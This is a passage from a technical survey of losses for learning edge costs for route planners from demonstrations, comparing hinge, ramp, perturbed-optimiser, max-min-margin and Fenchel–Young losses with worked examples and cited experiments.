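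Replanning along the way can change the route even when nothing unexpected happens. For example, suppose routes D, E and F have three edges each. D shares its first edge with E and its last edge with F, while E and F share none. Drivers take D, E and F with probabilities 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36. D is the least popular route, but it is the best plan because it overlaps with both of the others. Its expected mismatch is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44, against 1.64 for E or F. After the first edge, the drivers on F have taken a different edge, and 56 per cent of the remaining drivers are on E. A planner that recomputes the marginals at this point switches to E. This cannot happen with fixed edge costs, because the rest of a cheapest path is always a cheapest path from the planner's current position.

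The same example shows that the dependence on the trip comes from the task loss, not the maximum-entropy model. Suppose drivers who begin at the end of that first edge choose between D and E in the same proportions as drivers who pass through it. Then D must cost less than E for the full trip, but the remainder of E must cost less than the remainder of D for the shorter one. Since the two routes share their first edge, no set of edge costs can satisfy both requirements. A navigation service that stores one cost per edge will therefore have some excess mismatch on one of the two trips, whatever loss it used in training.

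## Training directly on path mismatch

The hinge loss and the log-likelihood both replace the mismatch with a function of the costs that is easier to minimise. The alternative is to keep the mismatch of the planned path as the training loss and find a useful gradient for it. A tiny change in the costs usually leaves the planned path unchanged, so every such method has to measure the effect of a larger change. The methods differ in how they make that change and, less obviously, in how they define a mismatch.

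### Planning a second time on altered costs

Vlastelica and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and call it twice for each training example.

1. Plan on the learned costs c, which gives the path ŷ.
2. Work out how the loss changes with each entry of the path vector. For the plain mismatch, the answer is 1 for every edge off the demonstrated path and 0 for every edge on it.
3. Add λ times these numbers to the edge costs and plan again, which gives a path y_λ.
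4. Use (y_λ − ŷ)/λ as the gradient with respect to the costs.

A descent step then raises the cost of edges that only the first plan uses and lowers the cost of edges that only the second plan uses. Suppose the planner returns route A, which costs 10, while the demonstrator took route B, which costs 11. Each route has four edges, and they share none. With λ = 0.1, the altered cost of A is 10.4, the planner returns A again and the gradient is zero. With λ = 0.5, the altered cost of A is 12 and the planner returns B. The gradient is then −2 on each edge of A and +2 on each edge of B. A step of size 0.1 changes the cost of A to 10.8 and the cost of B to 10.2, so B becomes the cheapest route.

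This gradient is exact, but it belongs to a different function from the mismatch:

f_λ(c, y) = the smallest value of L(y′, y) + (c·y′ − c·ŷ)/λ over all paths y′

In the example, f_λ is the cost gap between B and A divided by λ, capped at 4. It replaces the vertical step in the mismatch with a slope of width 4λ. The method works with any planner that minimises a sum of this form. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* applies it to maps that change over time, using a path vector that records which vertex the agent occupies at each time step. A loss summed over this vector also penalises occupying the right vertex at the wrong time.

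For a single example, a very small λ gives the correct gradient of the mismatch, which is zero. A small λ is more useful when the gradient is averaged over a continuous range of contexts, because a few contexts lie close to a tie and each contributes a gradient proportional to 1/λ. But a training batch would rarely contain such a context. Vlastelica and colleagues therefore recommend a λ large enough to change the plan, so that the added term is about as large as the costs, and report that the exact value did not matter much.

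Their main test on paths used the Warcraft maps, with 10,000 training images for each grid size. The first five layers of ResNet18, a standard image network, predicted a cost for every cell, and a planner found the lowest-cost path from the top left corner of the map to the bottom right. The training loss was the Hamming distance, which counts the cells that lie on either the planner's path or the correct path but not both. For comparison, they trained a full ResNet18 to predict the path without a planner.

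| Grid | With Dijkstra, training maps | With Dijkstra, new maps | Without a planner, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 99.7% | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18 × 18 | 98.9% | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24 × 24 | 97.8% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 97.4% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are the share of planned paths whose true cost is optimal, which means their true-cost regret is zero. A planned path can be optimal without matching the demonstrated one, because a map often has several shortest paths and the training data contain only one of them. The network without a planner fitted at least 95 per cent of its training maps, so it had largely memorised them. The experiment shows that the gradient can train a network through an exact planner, but it does not test disagreement between demonstrators, since every demonstration was a shortest path under the same hidden costs.

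### Interpolation and the three-way tie

Vlastelica and colleagues prove that f_λ never exceeds the loss it interpolates if that loss is linear in the path vector, as the mismatch is. A small f_λ is therefore not evidence of a small mismatch. Setting y′ = y in the definition shows that f_λ is also at most (c·y − c·ŷ)/λ, the suboptimality loss divided by λ. When λ is large enough, the second plan is always the demonstrated path, and f_λ equals this bound. With the Hamming distance, their rule of thumb for λ roughly cancels the cost of the demonstrated cells and doubles the cost of the others, so the second plan will usually be the demonstrated path.

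The suboptimality loss has a degenerate minimum where all paths have the same cost, and f_λ inherits it. If all three routes on Map 1 cost the same, f_λ is zero for every driver, whichever route the planner returns.

Training moves towards this tie. Suppose that A, the best plan, is cheaper than B and C by less than 4λ. The 40 per cent of drivers who take A contribute no gradient, because the planner already returns their route. The gradients from the other 60 per cent raise the cost of A and lower the cost of the routes those drivers took, until the routes tie. If the gap is larger than 4λ, no driver contributes a gradient and A stays the cheapest. C would also stay the cheapest if it started with a gap that large, so the outcome depends on where training started.

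### Noisy decisions in inverse optimization

Inverse optimization has a similar problem. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2018) showed in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* that methods based on suboptimality can be statistically inconsistent when the observed decisions are noisy, so their estimates can stay wrong however much data they use.

A noisy minority is enough to cause this. Suppose the cost of a route is its time in minutes plus w times its toll in euros, and the true value of w is 1. In one context, a toll of 10 euros saves 20 minutes, so paying is better. In another, a toll of 1 euro saves half a minute, so the free road is better. The two contexts are equally common, and in each, 90 per cent of drivers take the better route. Any w between 0.5 and 2 gives the right plan in both.

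The suboptimality loss is lowest at w = 2. In the first context, each driver who wrongly takes the free road has a loss of 20 − 10w under the learned costs, which shrinks as w rises. In the second, each driver who wrongly pays the toll has a loss of w − 0.5, which grows only a tenth as fast. Training therefore raises w until the two routes in the first context cost the same. At any value slightly above 2, the planner avoids a toll that 90 per cent of drivers pay.

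Aswani and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between the observed decision and the decision that is optimal under the learned costs. They prove that this estimate is consistent under suitable conditions and that computing it is NP-hard in general. Their theory covers convex problems with continuous decisions. For paths, the squared distance between two vectors of zeros and ones is the Hamming distance, so their approach directly minimises a mismatch between paths. In the toll example, every w between 0.5 and 2 minimises this loss, as it should. But the loss is again piecewise constant, and exhaustive search is feasible only when there are few weights. Besbes and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every recorded decision is exactly optimal, and they name noisy feedback as a possible extension.

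### The ramp loss

A small change to the structured hinge gives a loss that handles disagreement correctly. The hinge compares the demonstrated path with its strongest rival. The ramp loss puts the planned path in place of the demonstrated one:

R(c, y) = the largest value of c·ŷ − c·y′ + L(y′, y) over all paths y′

It equals the hinge loss minus the suboptimality loss. Since both are convex in the costs, their difference generally isn't.

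Choosing y′ = ŷ shows that R is at least the mismatch of the planned path. R is also at most the largest possible mismatch, because no path has a lower cost than ŷ. On Map 1, the hinge loss can reach 8 for one driver who takes an unusual route, whereas the ramp loss is at most 4.

The ramp loss is calibrated whenever the mismatch L is a distance. Let z be the path with the lowest expected mismatch, and set each path's cost to its mismatch with z. The planner then returns z, and by the triangle inequality the ramp loss for a driver who took path y is L(z, y). Since the ramp loss is never below the mismatch, the lowest expected ramp loss equals the lowest expected mismatch, and the excess mismatch is at most the excess ramp loss. The calibration function therefore satisfies H(ε) ≥ ε.

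The losses compare as follows on Map 1, where the best plan is A:

| Costs of A, B, C | Expected mismatch of the plan | Hinge | Ramp | f_λ with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.40 to 2.88 | **4.00** | 4.00 | **0** |
| 0, 4, 4 | 2.40 | 4.80 | **2.40** | 0.60 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 2.88 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a drawback of giving up convexity. Its costs make C the lowest-cost route by the full margin. From there, a small change in the costs leaves the ramp loss at 4 for the drivers on A and B and cannot lower it for the drivers on C, where it is already zero. A descent method that reaches these costs therefore finds no small change that lowers the loss, even though C is the worst route on this map. The guarantee applies to the global minimum, which training may not find.

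McAllester and Keshet (2011), in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*, proved that the ramp loss is consistent for structured prediction with linear scores. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the task risk approaches the lowest value that any linear score function can reach. Their baseline is the best cost function of the chosen form, so they do not need classical calibration theory's assumption that training can choose any costs. They proved the same kind of consistency for the probit loss, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights and averages the task loss of the resulting predictions.

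### Averaging over random costs

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) adds the noise to the costs, which a neural network can produce. The method draws an independent random number Z_e for each edge, plans on c + σZ, and averages the path vectors over many draws. This average is a vector of edge probabilities that changes smoothly with c. The plain mismatch is linear in the planned path, so applying it to the average gives the expected mismatch of planning with randomised costs. If each edge has its own weight, this expected mismatch is the probit loss.

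When the noise is Gaussian, the gradient of the expected mismatch is

the expected value of L(ŷ(c + σZ), y) × Z / σ

To estimate the gradient, one draws the noise, plans once, counts the mismatch and multiplies the noise vector by that count. If draws that raise an edge's cost tend to give plans with a lower mismatch, the gradient for that edge is negative and training raises its cost. One can compute this estimate without knowing how the planner works. Berthet and colleagues note that one draw per example can be enough, because stochastic gradient descent averages out the error over many steps, and that several draws can run in parallel. However, Gaussian noise can make an edge cost negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm requires nonnegative costs.

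The slope of the expected mismatch with respect to the costs depends heavily on the amount of noise. In the earlier example, the demonstrator took a route with a cost of 11 when another had a cost of 10. With σ = 0.5, the planner returns the demonstrated route in 24 per cent of draws. The expected mismatch is 3.04, and it falls by about 0.09 when the cost of the other route rises from 10 to 10.1. With σ = 0.1, the planner returns the demonstrated route in only about one draw in 5,000, and the slope is 80 times smaller. With very large noise, the slope is again small because the costs hardly affect the plan.

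Berthet and colleagues show that multiplying the costs by a constant has the same effect on the average path as dividing the noise by that constant. The scale of the learned costs therefore also implicitly controls the randomness. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) studies this estimator when the costs are regularised, but does not change the method.

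### What a low expected mismatch guarantees

If the randomised planner returns each path y with probability r_y, its expected mismatch is the sum over all paths of r_y times the expected mismatch of y. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it is minimised by putting all the probability on the Bayes-optimal plan. A randomised planner can approach this minimum by making the costs large compared with the noise, but it cannot reach it.

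In use, the planner normally runs without noise. A short argument shows that this is safe if training has come close enough to the global optimum. Let ŷ be the path that the planner returns on the costs alone. Whenever the noise by itself would make ŷ the cheapest path, ŷ is also the cheapest under the costs plus the noise. Let κ be the smallest probability, over all paths, that pure noise makes a given path the cheapest. The randomised planner then returns ŷ with probability at least κ, so

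excess of the randomised planner ≥ κ × excess of ŷ

The expected mismatch is therefore calibrated, with H(ε) ≥ κε, as long as every path has a positive probability of having the lowest cost under noise alone. κ is one third on Map 1 and about 0.29 on Map 2 with independent Gaussian noise on every edge. On large networks κ becomes tiny, but the bound is then often too pessimistic. For a row of ten two-way forks, κ is about 0.001, but applying the argument to each fork separately gives one half instead.

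The expected mismatch is not convex. With two routes, it is shaped like a smoothed step, flat on both sides. Even so, in a single context where training can set every edge cost freely, it has no false minimum like that of the ramp loss. Adding a small multiple of 1 − p_e to the cost of each edge e, where p_e is the drivers' marginal probability of using edge e, raises the cost of every path in proportion to its expected mismatch. For any fixed draw of the noise, the new plan cannot have a higher expected mismatch than the old one, and for some draws it has a lower one. So some small change always improves the loss, unless all plans are equally good.

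False minima return when contexts share weights. Suppose a model has one weight. In one context, the plan is right when the weight is below 1 and otherwise differs from the demonstration by 4 edges. In another, the plan is right when the weight is above 3 and otherwise differs by 10 edges. The best weight is therefore above 3. But if training starts at 0.5 with little noise, the first context keeps the weight low, and the weight is so far from 3 that the second context contributes almost no gradient. More noise at the start would increase the second context's contribution, but it would also blur the differences between plans.

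### Squared error on the averaged path

Berthet and colleagues point out that one can apply any differentiable loss to the averaged path. The choice of loss changes what training aims for. On actual paths, the squared distance is the Hamming distance, so it seems a natural measure of mismatch. On an averaged path with edge probabilities m_e, its expected value is

the sum of (m_e − p_e)² + p_e(1 − p_e) over all edges

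Only the first term depends on the model. The loss is lowest when the model's edge probabilities equal the drivers' edge marginals, so the randomised planner has to reproduce the disagreement instead of choosing the best plan. On Map 2, the two losses rank three planners differently:

| Planner on Map 2 | Expected mismatch | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Always B | **1.88** | 3.76 |
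| Each route as often as the drivers | 2.10 | **2.10** |

The learned costs depend on how the planner randomises. Under the exponential path model of the maximum-entropy method, matching the edge marginals on Map 2 also determines the route probabilities, so training gives the same route costs as training on the log-likelihood. Planning with these costs returns A, the wrong route, even though the squared error is at its minimum. As before, planning on the edge marginals instead corrects this.

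If the randomness comes from independent Gaussian noise on the edges, the same edge probabilities lead to different costs. With equal route costs, A is the cheapest in 42 per cent of draws and B and C in 29 per cent each, because B and C share most of their noise. To bring A down to 40 per cent when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, A has to cost about 0.20 more than B, and C about 0.11 more than B. The planner then returns B, the best plan, but this is partly luck. If the shares were 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, B would still be better than A by 0.20 edges, but matching those shares would make A the cheapest. Squared error with Gaussian noise is therefore not calibrated either.

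Berthet and colleagues tested squared error through a perturbed optimiser on 21 data sets where the task is to rank labels. With a fixed noise level, their method had a higher rank correlation than the black-box method of Vlastelica and colleagues on only 1 data set. When they also tuned the noise level on each data set, it was higher on 18. On one data set, tuning raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.93. Many of the differences between the two methods are small, however, and the black-box method did not get the same extra tuning. The task was also ranking rather than routing, but the result suggests that comparisons between gradient estimators mean little unless researchers report how they set the noise.

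### A separate cost function for each driver

Disagreement between drivers would matter less if the model could assign different costs to their routes. Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork make this possible without driver labels in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025). They train an encoder that compresses each recorded route into a few numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into edge costs. Training adds noise to the costs and runs Dijkstra's algorithm once per recorded route. The method replaces the mismatch with a convex loss built from the perturbed planner, so the gradient is the recorded path minus the planned one.

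This changes what a planner can do when it has information about the driver. For a new trip by an unknown driver, it still has to choose one route. If it samples a set of costs from the learned distribution, it can at best reproduce the drivers' shares, which on Map 2 gives an expected mismatch of 2.10 instead of 1.88.

Lahoud and colleagues also give a condition under which the noise should not favour any route. If all routes have the same number of edges and every edge has independent noise of the same variance, then routes of equal cost still have equal means and variances after the noise is added. They conclude that such routes influence the gradient with the same probability. Map 2 is a counterexample. All its routes have four edges, but at equal costs the planner returns A in 42 per cent of draws and B in 29 per cent. The condition makes the variances equal but does not account for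 the correlation between routes that overlap. A flexible cost function can correct for this during training, as it can with the exponential model.

### Comparing the search with the demonstration

In _Path Planning using Neural A* Search_, Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues (2020) argue that a black-box method ignores the internal steps of the search, which makes training harder. Their planner, Neural A*, passes gradients through those steps.

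A network turns the map, the start and the goal into a guidance cost for each node of a grid. In the forward pass, an ordinary A* search repeatedly selects the node with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. In the backward pass, the method treats each selection as a softmax, which gives every candidate node a weight that falls exponentially with its sum, so changing a guidance cost has a gradual effect on which node comes next. Yonetani and colleagues switch off some of the gradient paths because keeping all of them exhausted the 16 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card.

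The training loss compares the demonstrated path with the search history, which is every node the search selected, not with the path it returned. It counts the nodes that belong to only one of the two sets and divides by the number of nodes on the map. *Contrastive Diffusion Guidance for Spatial Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that the last stage of the search, which traces the path back from the goal, is still not differentiable, so the loss has to be computed on the search history.

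The loss compares the demonstrated path with every node the search selects, including nodes that are not on the returned path. Suppose the demonstrated path has five nodes. A search that selects all five and seven others disagrees with it on seven nodes, even if it returns exactly the demonstrated path. A search that goes straight to the goal but replaces one node disagrees on only two, the missing node and its replacement. The second search gets the lower loss, although its path is wrong. This is deliberate, since Yonetani and colleagues want both accurate paths and short searches, but the loss penalizes extra search even for someone who cares only about the path.

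The selected nodes include every node on the returned path, so the count is an upper bound on the path mismatch measured in nodes. An upper bound is not necessarily calibrated, however. When drivers disagree, selecting a node that more than half of them use lowers the expected loss even if the returned path avoids that node. The softmax gradient is also not the gradient of this count, so even a complete analysis of the loss would not show where training ends up.

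Unlike the costs in the previous section, the guidance costs in Neural A* can differ from trip to trip, because its network receives the start and the goal. This is an advantage because a Bayes-optimal plan sometimes requires costs that depend on the trip, but the planner has to run the network again for every trip. Yonetani and colleagues report that Neural A* predicted pedestrians' paths in surveillance images more accurately than either the method of Vlastelica and colleagues or maximum margin planning.

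### Differentiating through policy optimisation

There may be no exact planner for a robot arm with continuous movements. In that case, reinforcement learning takes the planner's place and improves a policy by trial and error, using a learned reward (the negative of the cost). *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains the reward by differentiating through this process.

1. Run the current policy and compute the learned reward of the states that it visits.
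2. Update the policy to increase that reward. The new policy parameters are a differentiable function of the reward parameters.
3. At states from the demonstrations, measure the squared difference between the new policy's action and the expert's.
4. Use the chain rule to find how this error depends on the reward, through the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce it.

The mismatch here is the error in single actions at states the expert visited, not a comparison of complete paths, so it does not measure how far the policy drifts after a mistake. When experts act differently, squared error also favours the average action. If half steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the action with the lowest error is to drive straight at it. Szot and colleagues perform one policy update for each reward update, so the gradient reflects how the reward affects the next policy, not the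 eventual optimal policy.

The BC-IRL experiments test whether a reward learned in one set of situations can be used to train a new policy in another. In a reaching task with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. On such goals, BC-IRL succeeded 100 per cent of the time and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a maximum-entropy method, succeeded 96 per cent of the time. When the goals came from a cube with sides of 0.55 metres, a new policy trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for AIRL. Reusing the BC-IRL policy without retraining gave 48 per cent, so the reward transferred better than the policy did.

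A simpler task, in which a point has to move to the centre of a plane, suggests why. The four demonstrations approach the centre along the arms of an X. BC-IRL learned a reward that rises smoothly towards the centre from everywhere. AIRL learned a high reward on the X and a uniformly low one elsewhere, so a policy that starts away from the X gets little indication of which way to move. From new starting points, the average final distance to the goal was 0.04 for BC-IRL and 0.53 for AIRL, although the AIRL results varied widely between runs. Training the policy on AIRL's reward for three times as long reduced its distance to 0.08.

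So most of the gap in the simpler task came from how easily reinforcement learning could find the high-reward states, not from where the reward was highest. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path whether or not the costs vary smoothly, so a smoother cost map would not help a route planner in the same way. The planner could still benefit from more accurate costs in places the demonstrations never reach, but the arm results do not separate the two effects.

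## Convex losses built to be calibrated

When drivers disagree, the hinge loss can end in a tie, and the log-likelihood gives the wrong route under the default decoding. The ramp loss is calibrated but not convex. Another approach is to start from the task loss and derive a convex surrogate that is calibrated to it. One family of these surrogates uses the mismatch as the payoff in a game between a planner and an adversary. Another learns the edge marginals and uses the mismatch only when decoding.

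### A game against an imitator

When the mismatch is symmetric, as it is for routes with the same number of edges, the structured hinge loss equals

c·y + the largest value of ℓ(y, q) − c·q over all distributions q on paths

Here ℓ(z, q) is the expected mismatch from planning z when drivers follow q, and c·q is the average cost of their paths. Replacing the single rival path with a distribution does not change the maximum, because a linear function of q always reaches its maximum at a single path.

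Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, replace the demonstrated path inside the maximum with the best plan for q:

S(c, y) = c·y + the largest value over q of [the lowest value over z of ℓ(z, q) − c·q]

In the max-min-margin loss, an adversary proposes a population of drivers q, and a predictor responds with the plan z that has the lowest mismatch for that population. The adversary chooses q to maximize this mismatch minus the learned cost of the paths its drivers take.

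The slope of the loss with respect to the cost of edge e is y_e − μ_e, where μ_e is the share of the adversary's drivers who use e. Training therefore raises the cost of edges that the adversary uses more than the real drivers do. At the minimum, one of the adversary's best choices has the same edge marginals as the real drivers.

Let p be the real distribution of drivers and z* the best plan for it. We can show in two steps that, for any task loss that is zero only for a correct plan, the lowest expected surrogate loss equals the lowest expected mismatch.

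1. The adversary can always copy the drivers exactly. With q = p, the cost terms cancel on average, so the expected loss is at least ℓ(z*, p) whatever the costs are.
2. Set the cost of each path to its mismatch with z*. If the predictor answers every q with z*, then ℓ(z*, q) − c·q is zero, so the adversary gains nothing. The loss for a driver on path y is then at most L(z*, y), and its average is at most ℓ(z*, p).

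Neither step needs the triangle inequality or a dominant path. Edge costs can represent the path costs in step 2 up to a constant, because the mismatch with a fixed plan is a sum over edges.

| Map | Costs of A, B, C | Expected hinge | Expected max-min-margin loss | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | **4.00** | 2.67 | any route |
| 1 | 0, 4, 4 | 4.80 | **2.40** | A |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | **3.40** | 1.93 | B or C |
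| 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 3.76 | **1.88** | B |

The minima of the new loss are 2.40 and 1.88, which equal the mismatches of the best plans. The three-way tie on Map 1 now has a higher loss than the costs that favour A. This is because the adversary's worst population at a tie is an even split, in which a third of the drivers still match any given plan.

With two routes and a loss of 1 for a wrong plan, the formula becomes max(0, (1 − α)/2, −α), where α is the margin. At a tie (α = 0), it equals 1/2, but the planner may choose the wrong route and incur a loss of 1, so this surrogate is not an upper bound on the mismatch of the cheapest path.

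### When the cheapest path is the right one

Nowak-Vila and colleagues give a linear calibration bound for a symmetric task loss. If the best plan for every population has a share of at least 1/C in that population, the excess mismatch is at most C times the excess loss. The best plan's share is always at least 1/3 on Map 1 and 4/15 on Map 2, so C is 3 and 3.75 respectively.

The scale of a loss is arbitrary, so a fair comparison with the log-likelihood uses the factor by which training must reduce the initial excess. On Map 1, zero costs have an excess max-min-margin loss of 0.27, and guaranteeing a plan within 0.1 edges of the best requires reducing it to 0.033, a factor of about 8. For the log-likelihood, the same guarantee, through Pinsker's inequality, requires reducing the excess from 0.011 to 0.0003 nats, a factor of about 35.

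No finite C exists when the best plan can be one that nobody takes, so the bound is useless in that case. In Fei and Luo's star-shaped example, demonstrators split evenly between three leaves and never choose the centre O, which is the best prediction. The costs that made the hinge loss fail there also minimise the max-min-margin loss, so the lowest-cost rule again returns a leaf. This is an exception to the 2022 claim by Nowak-Vila and colleagues that the loss is always consistent under that rule. The proof sketch in the 2020 paper excludes such cases by assuming that the drivers' marginals almost never lie on the boundary of the possible values.

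The exception is less troubling with edge costs. On a map without loops, if every edge has some drivers and one plan is strictly the best, the costs that minimise the loss give that plan the lowest total cost. For example, a map might have three two-way forks in a row, with a third of drivers on each of the routes 100, 010 and 001. Nobody takes 000, the best plan, but the planner still returns it because every edge has drivers.

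A different decoding rule, in which the predictor commits first to a probability mix of plans, works without these conditions. The value of the game stays the same by the minimax theorem, and the predictor's best mix has an average mismatch of at most S(c, y) with every path y. The max-min-margin loss is therefore an upper bound on the mismatch of this randomised plan. The two have the same lowest expected value, so the excess mismatch is at most the excess loss, which gives H(ε) ≥ ε. In the star example, the predictor's best mix puts all its probability on O.

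### Adversarial inverse optimal control

*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) uses such a game to learn cost functions. Both players choose policies, which prescribe an action in each state. The loss compares the two players' positions at each time step and adds up the penalties. The learner tries to minimize the expected loss, and the adversary tries to maximize it, but the adversary's average feature totals must equal the demonstrated ones. The learned weights are the Lagrange multipliers of that constraint, one per feature.

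There are far too many policies for a complete payoff table, so for given weights the algorithm builds up a small one.

1. Start with a few deterministic policies for each player and calculate the payoff of every pair.
2. Find the equilibrium of this small game, in which each player uses a probability mix of its policies and neither can gain by changing its mix.
3. Plan the adversary's best response to the learner's mix. The reward of a state is its expected loss against the learner plus its weighted features, so this is an ordinary planning problem.
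4. Add the new policy to the table if it improves on the equilibrium, and solve the small game again.
5. Plan the learner's best response to the adversary's mix in the same way, and repeat until neither player can improve.

An outer loop then adjusts the weights by the difference between the adversary's feature totals and the demonstrated ones. Unlike maximum-entropy training, the algorithm never sums over all paths. Chen and colleagues point out that it therefore avoids the lower limit that this sum places on edge costs when a map has loops, even loops that no demonstration goes near.

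On a new map, the algorithm solves the game again with the learned weights, and the learner executes its equilibrium mixed strategy rather than the minimum-cost path under the learned costs. The weights in those costs describe what the adversary has to imitate, and the learner responds to the adversary.

How well this works depends on the features. On Map 1, if the features distinguish the three routes, the adversary has to use them in the proportions 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and the learner's best response is A. If all three routes have the same feature totals, the adversary can split its drivers evenly. The learner then also chooses each route a third of the time, and its expected mismatch is 2.67 edges whatever the real drivers do. On Map 2 the corresponding guarantee is 2.13 edges. Always planning B there would lower the mismatch to 1.88 with the actual drivers, but raise it to 4 if everyone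 took A.

Chen and colleagues prove that the method is consistent, meaning the learner minimises the true expected loss, when the features are rich enough that only the true policy satisfies the constraints. They also prove that with weaker features, the value of the game still bounds the loss on new problems whenever the true policy satisfies the constraints. The learner and demonstrator can have different abilities, since each player can have its own rules of movement. For example, a robot that has to go round barriers can learn from a slower one that can walk over them.

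In their main experiment, a simulated robot crossed a 9 × 9 grid to a target. It sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell, and the demonstrator's costs included random noise that was absent from the features. The researchers trained on 100 trajectories, tested on 100 others, and measured the distance between the imitator and the demonstrator over time. The adversarial method had a lower loss than maximum margin planning, which used the same distance as its margin, at every setting of grid size, noise and slipping that they tried. It also did better when the imitator slipped more than the demonstrator or faced obstacles that the demonstrator did not.

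A second experiment tested how well the methods imitated a human camera operator at high-school basketball games, with 23 recorded sequences for training and 23 for testing. The adversarial method had significantly lower error in the camera angle than three regression methods. Maximum margin planning had errors too large to fit on the chart.

These results agree with the theory, since maximum margin planning has trouble with noisy demonstrations. But the two methods differ in their decoding rules as well as their losses, since one returns a single policy and the other a mix. The comparison also omits the maximum-entropy method, the more obvious baseline for noisy demonstrations.

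### The restricted-max-margin loss

In their 2022 paper, Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose a smaller change to the hinge. They keep the demonstrated path y inside the maximum but limit the populations that the adversary may propose:

S(c, y) = c·y + the largest value of ℓ(y, q) − c·q over all q for which y is a best plan

The restriction drops every population for which planning y would be a mistake, including any in which all drivers take one rival route. Comparison with those single-route populations determines the ordinary hinge. For a driver on route A of Map 1, for example, the hinge lets the adversary send everyone along B, while the restricted loss requires it to leave at least a third of its drivers on A.

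With two routes, the restricted loss is half the hinge, so unlike the max-min-margin loss, it directly generalises the binary hinge. The restricted loss never exceeds the max-min-margin loss, which never exceeds the ordinary hinge.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the restricted loss is consistent if the hinge loss is consistent or if a best plan always has a probability above zero. Both maps satisfy the second condition.

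- On Map 1, a route is a best plan only if no other route is more popular, so its share is at least 1/3.
- On Map 2, A is a best plan only if its share is at least 7/15. B is a best plan only if it is at least as popular as C and planning it is no worse than planning A, which together require a share of at least 4/15. The same holds for C.

The restricted loss is therefore consistent on both maps, and it equals the max-min-margin loss in all four rows of the table above.

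Longer routes usually violate the condition. In the example with three forks, 000 is the best plan even though its probability is zero. The hinge is also inconsistent there if training can set the cost of each complete route freely, so neither part of the theorem applies. But with edge costs, the restricted loss splits into a separate term for each fork, and each term is half an ordinary two-route hinge. Training then finds the majority's option at every fork. The loss can therefore work when the condition fails, but the user has no general guarantee that it will.

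### Learning the marginals first

As with the repaired log-likelihood, we can use a surrogate to learn the edge marginals and correct for its mismatch with the task loss in the decoding rule. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (Blondel, 2019) develops this idea for a broad family of surrogates, the Fenchel–Young losses.

Let μ be a vector of edge probabilities, and choose a convex function Ω(μ). A regularised planner returns the vector μ(c) that minimises c·μ + Ω(μ). The loss measures how much worse the demonstrated path is by the same standard:

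S(c, y) = c·y + Ω(y) − the lowest value of c·μ + Ω(μ)

This loss is nonnegative and convex in the costs, and its gradient is y − μ(c). If Ω is zero for every vector of edge marginals, the loss is the suboptimality loss, and the planner returns a single cheapest path. If Ω is strictly convex, the planner spreads its probability over several paths. The expected gradient is zero when μ(c) equals the drivers' marginals, so training fits those marginals instead of settling on tied path costs.

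Several surrogates belong to this family.

| Choice of Ω | Resulting loss | What μ(c) is |
|---|---|---|
| Negative of the largest entropy of any path distribution with marginals μ | Log-likelihood | Edge marginals of the exponential path model |
| Half the squared length of μ, over possible path marginals | Projected quadratic loss | Possible marginals closest to −c |
| Half the squared length of μ, with no restriction on μ | Ordinary squared loss | −c itself |
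| The function that corresponds to random edge costs | Perturbed-planner loss | Average path over the noise |
| Negative of the lowest expected mismatch under μ | Max-min-margin loss | The adversary's edge marginals |

The entry for random costs follows from a classical result in economics, which Lin and colleagues explain. The expected utility of the best option under random shocks equals the value of a regularised choice problem, up to a constant. For a planner, the corresponding loss is c·y minus the average, over the noise, of the lowest noisy path cost, again up to a constant. Lahoud and colleagues minimise this convex loss with one planner call per recorded route. Unlike this loss, the expected mismatch and the squared error on the averaged path are not convex in the costs.

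The max-min-margin loss is the exception in the table because its Ω already contains the task loss and isn't strictly convex. Its intended prediction is the lowest-cost path. For the losses whose Ω is strictly convex, the matching rule computes μ(c) and then finds the shortest path with edge costs 1 − μ_e(c), which Blondel calls calibrated decoding.

### How strong the guarantee is

Nowak-Vila and colleagues proved a general calibration bound for smooth losses in 2019, which Blondel extended to losses with a Euclidean projection. In the notation used here,

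H(ε) ≥ ε² / (8βσ²)

The constant 1/β measures how strongly Ω curves, and σ measures the size of a plan when the task loss is written as a linear function of the marginals. For the two quadratic losses, β is 1, and if every path has T edges, σ² is T, so the bound is ε²/(8T). With four-edge paths, an excess surrogate risk below 0.0003 guarantees an excess mismatch below 0.1 edges.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues' bound for the log-likelihood is ε²/(8T²), a quarter of the bound that Pinsker's inequality gives when the largest mismatch is T. They also show that the exponent improves from 2 towards 1 as contexts with nearly tied plans become rarer.

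Blondel found that both the decoding rule and the projection matter in practice. On sixteen data sets for predicting ratings on an ordered scale, ordinary ridge regression had an average absolute error of 0.72. A squared loss with a matching decoding rule had an error of 0.47, and adding a projection onto the possible marginals during training lowered it to 0.43. In a separate test on ranking labels, adding the projection improved on the squared loss with the same decoding rule on five of six data sets. None of these tasks involved paths, but the results suggest that the output's structure still matters during training even when the decoding is correct.

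### The price of scoring every path separately

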